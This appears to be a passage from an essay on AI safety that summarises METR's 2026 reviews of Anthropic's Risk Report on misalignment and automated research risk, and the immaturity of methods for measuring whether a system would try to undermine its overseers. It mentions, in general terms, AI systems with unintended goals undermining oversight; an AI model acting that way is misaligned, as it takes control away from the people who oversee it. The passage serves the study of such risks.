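*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examined Anthropic's claim that its models of July 2026 posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that their makers did not intend. The review was light and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review, although METR says the company redacted nothing. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but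 it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in the risk.

METR agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less weight to their training and safeguards. This is a capability claim, like the ones that reassured people in 1965, but it applies to particular models on a particular date. It may not hold for long. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research.

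Impossibility claims did not directly cause any of these gaps. Anthropic ran the tests to find out how well its models could break into computers, so it plainly thought they might. It lacked a reliable way to predict how they would behave. Cotra calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" and notes there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system would try to undermine its overseers. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) summarises a July workshop where speakers described tests that use a fraction of the computing power a model has in real use, and benchmarks on which models have overtaken the experts who grade them. Companies also release new models faster than anyone can study the old ones.

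The arguments may still have delayed safety work indirectly, because the science might be more mature if people had not laughed at it in the 2000s. But much of it had to wait for models like Mythos 5. Before they existed, nobody could have restarted a run with altered evidence or looked for signs of bias in a model's internal activity. An earlier start could still have produced more trained researchers, and independent reviewers with an established right to publish, a right METR did not have in October 2026.
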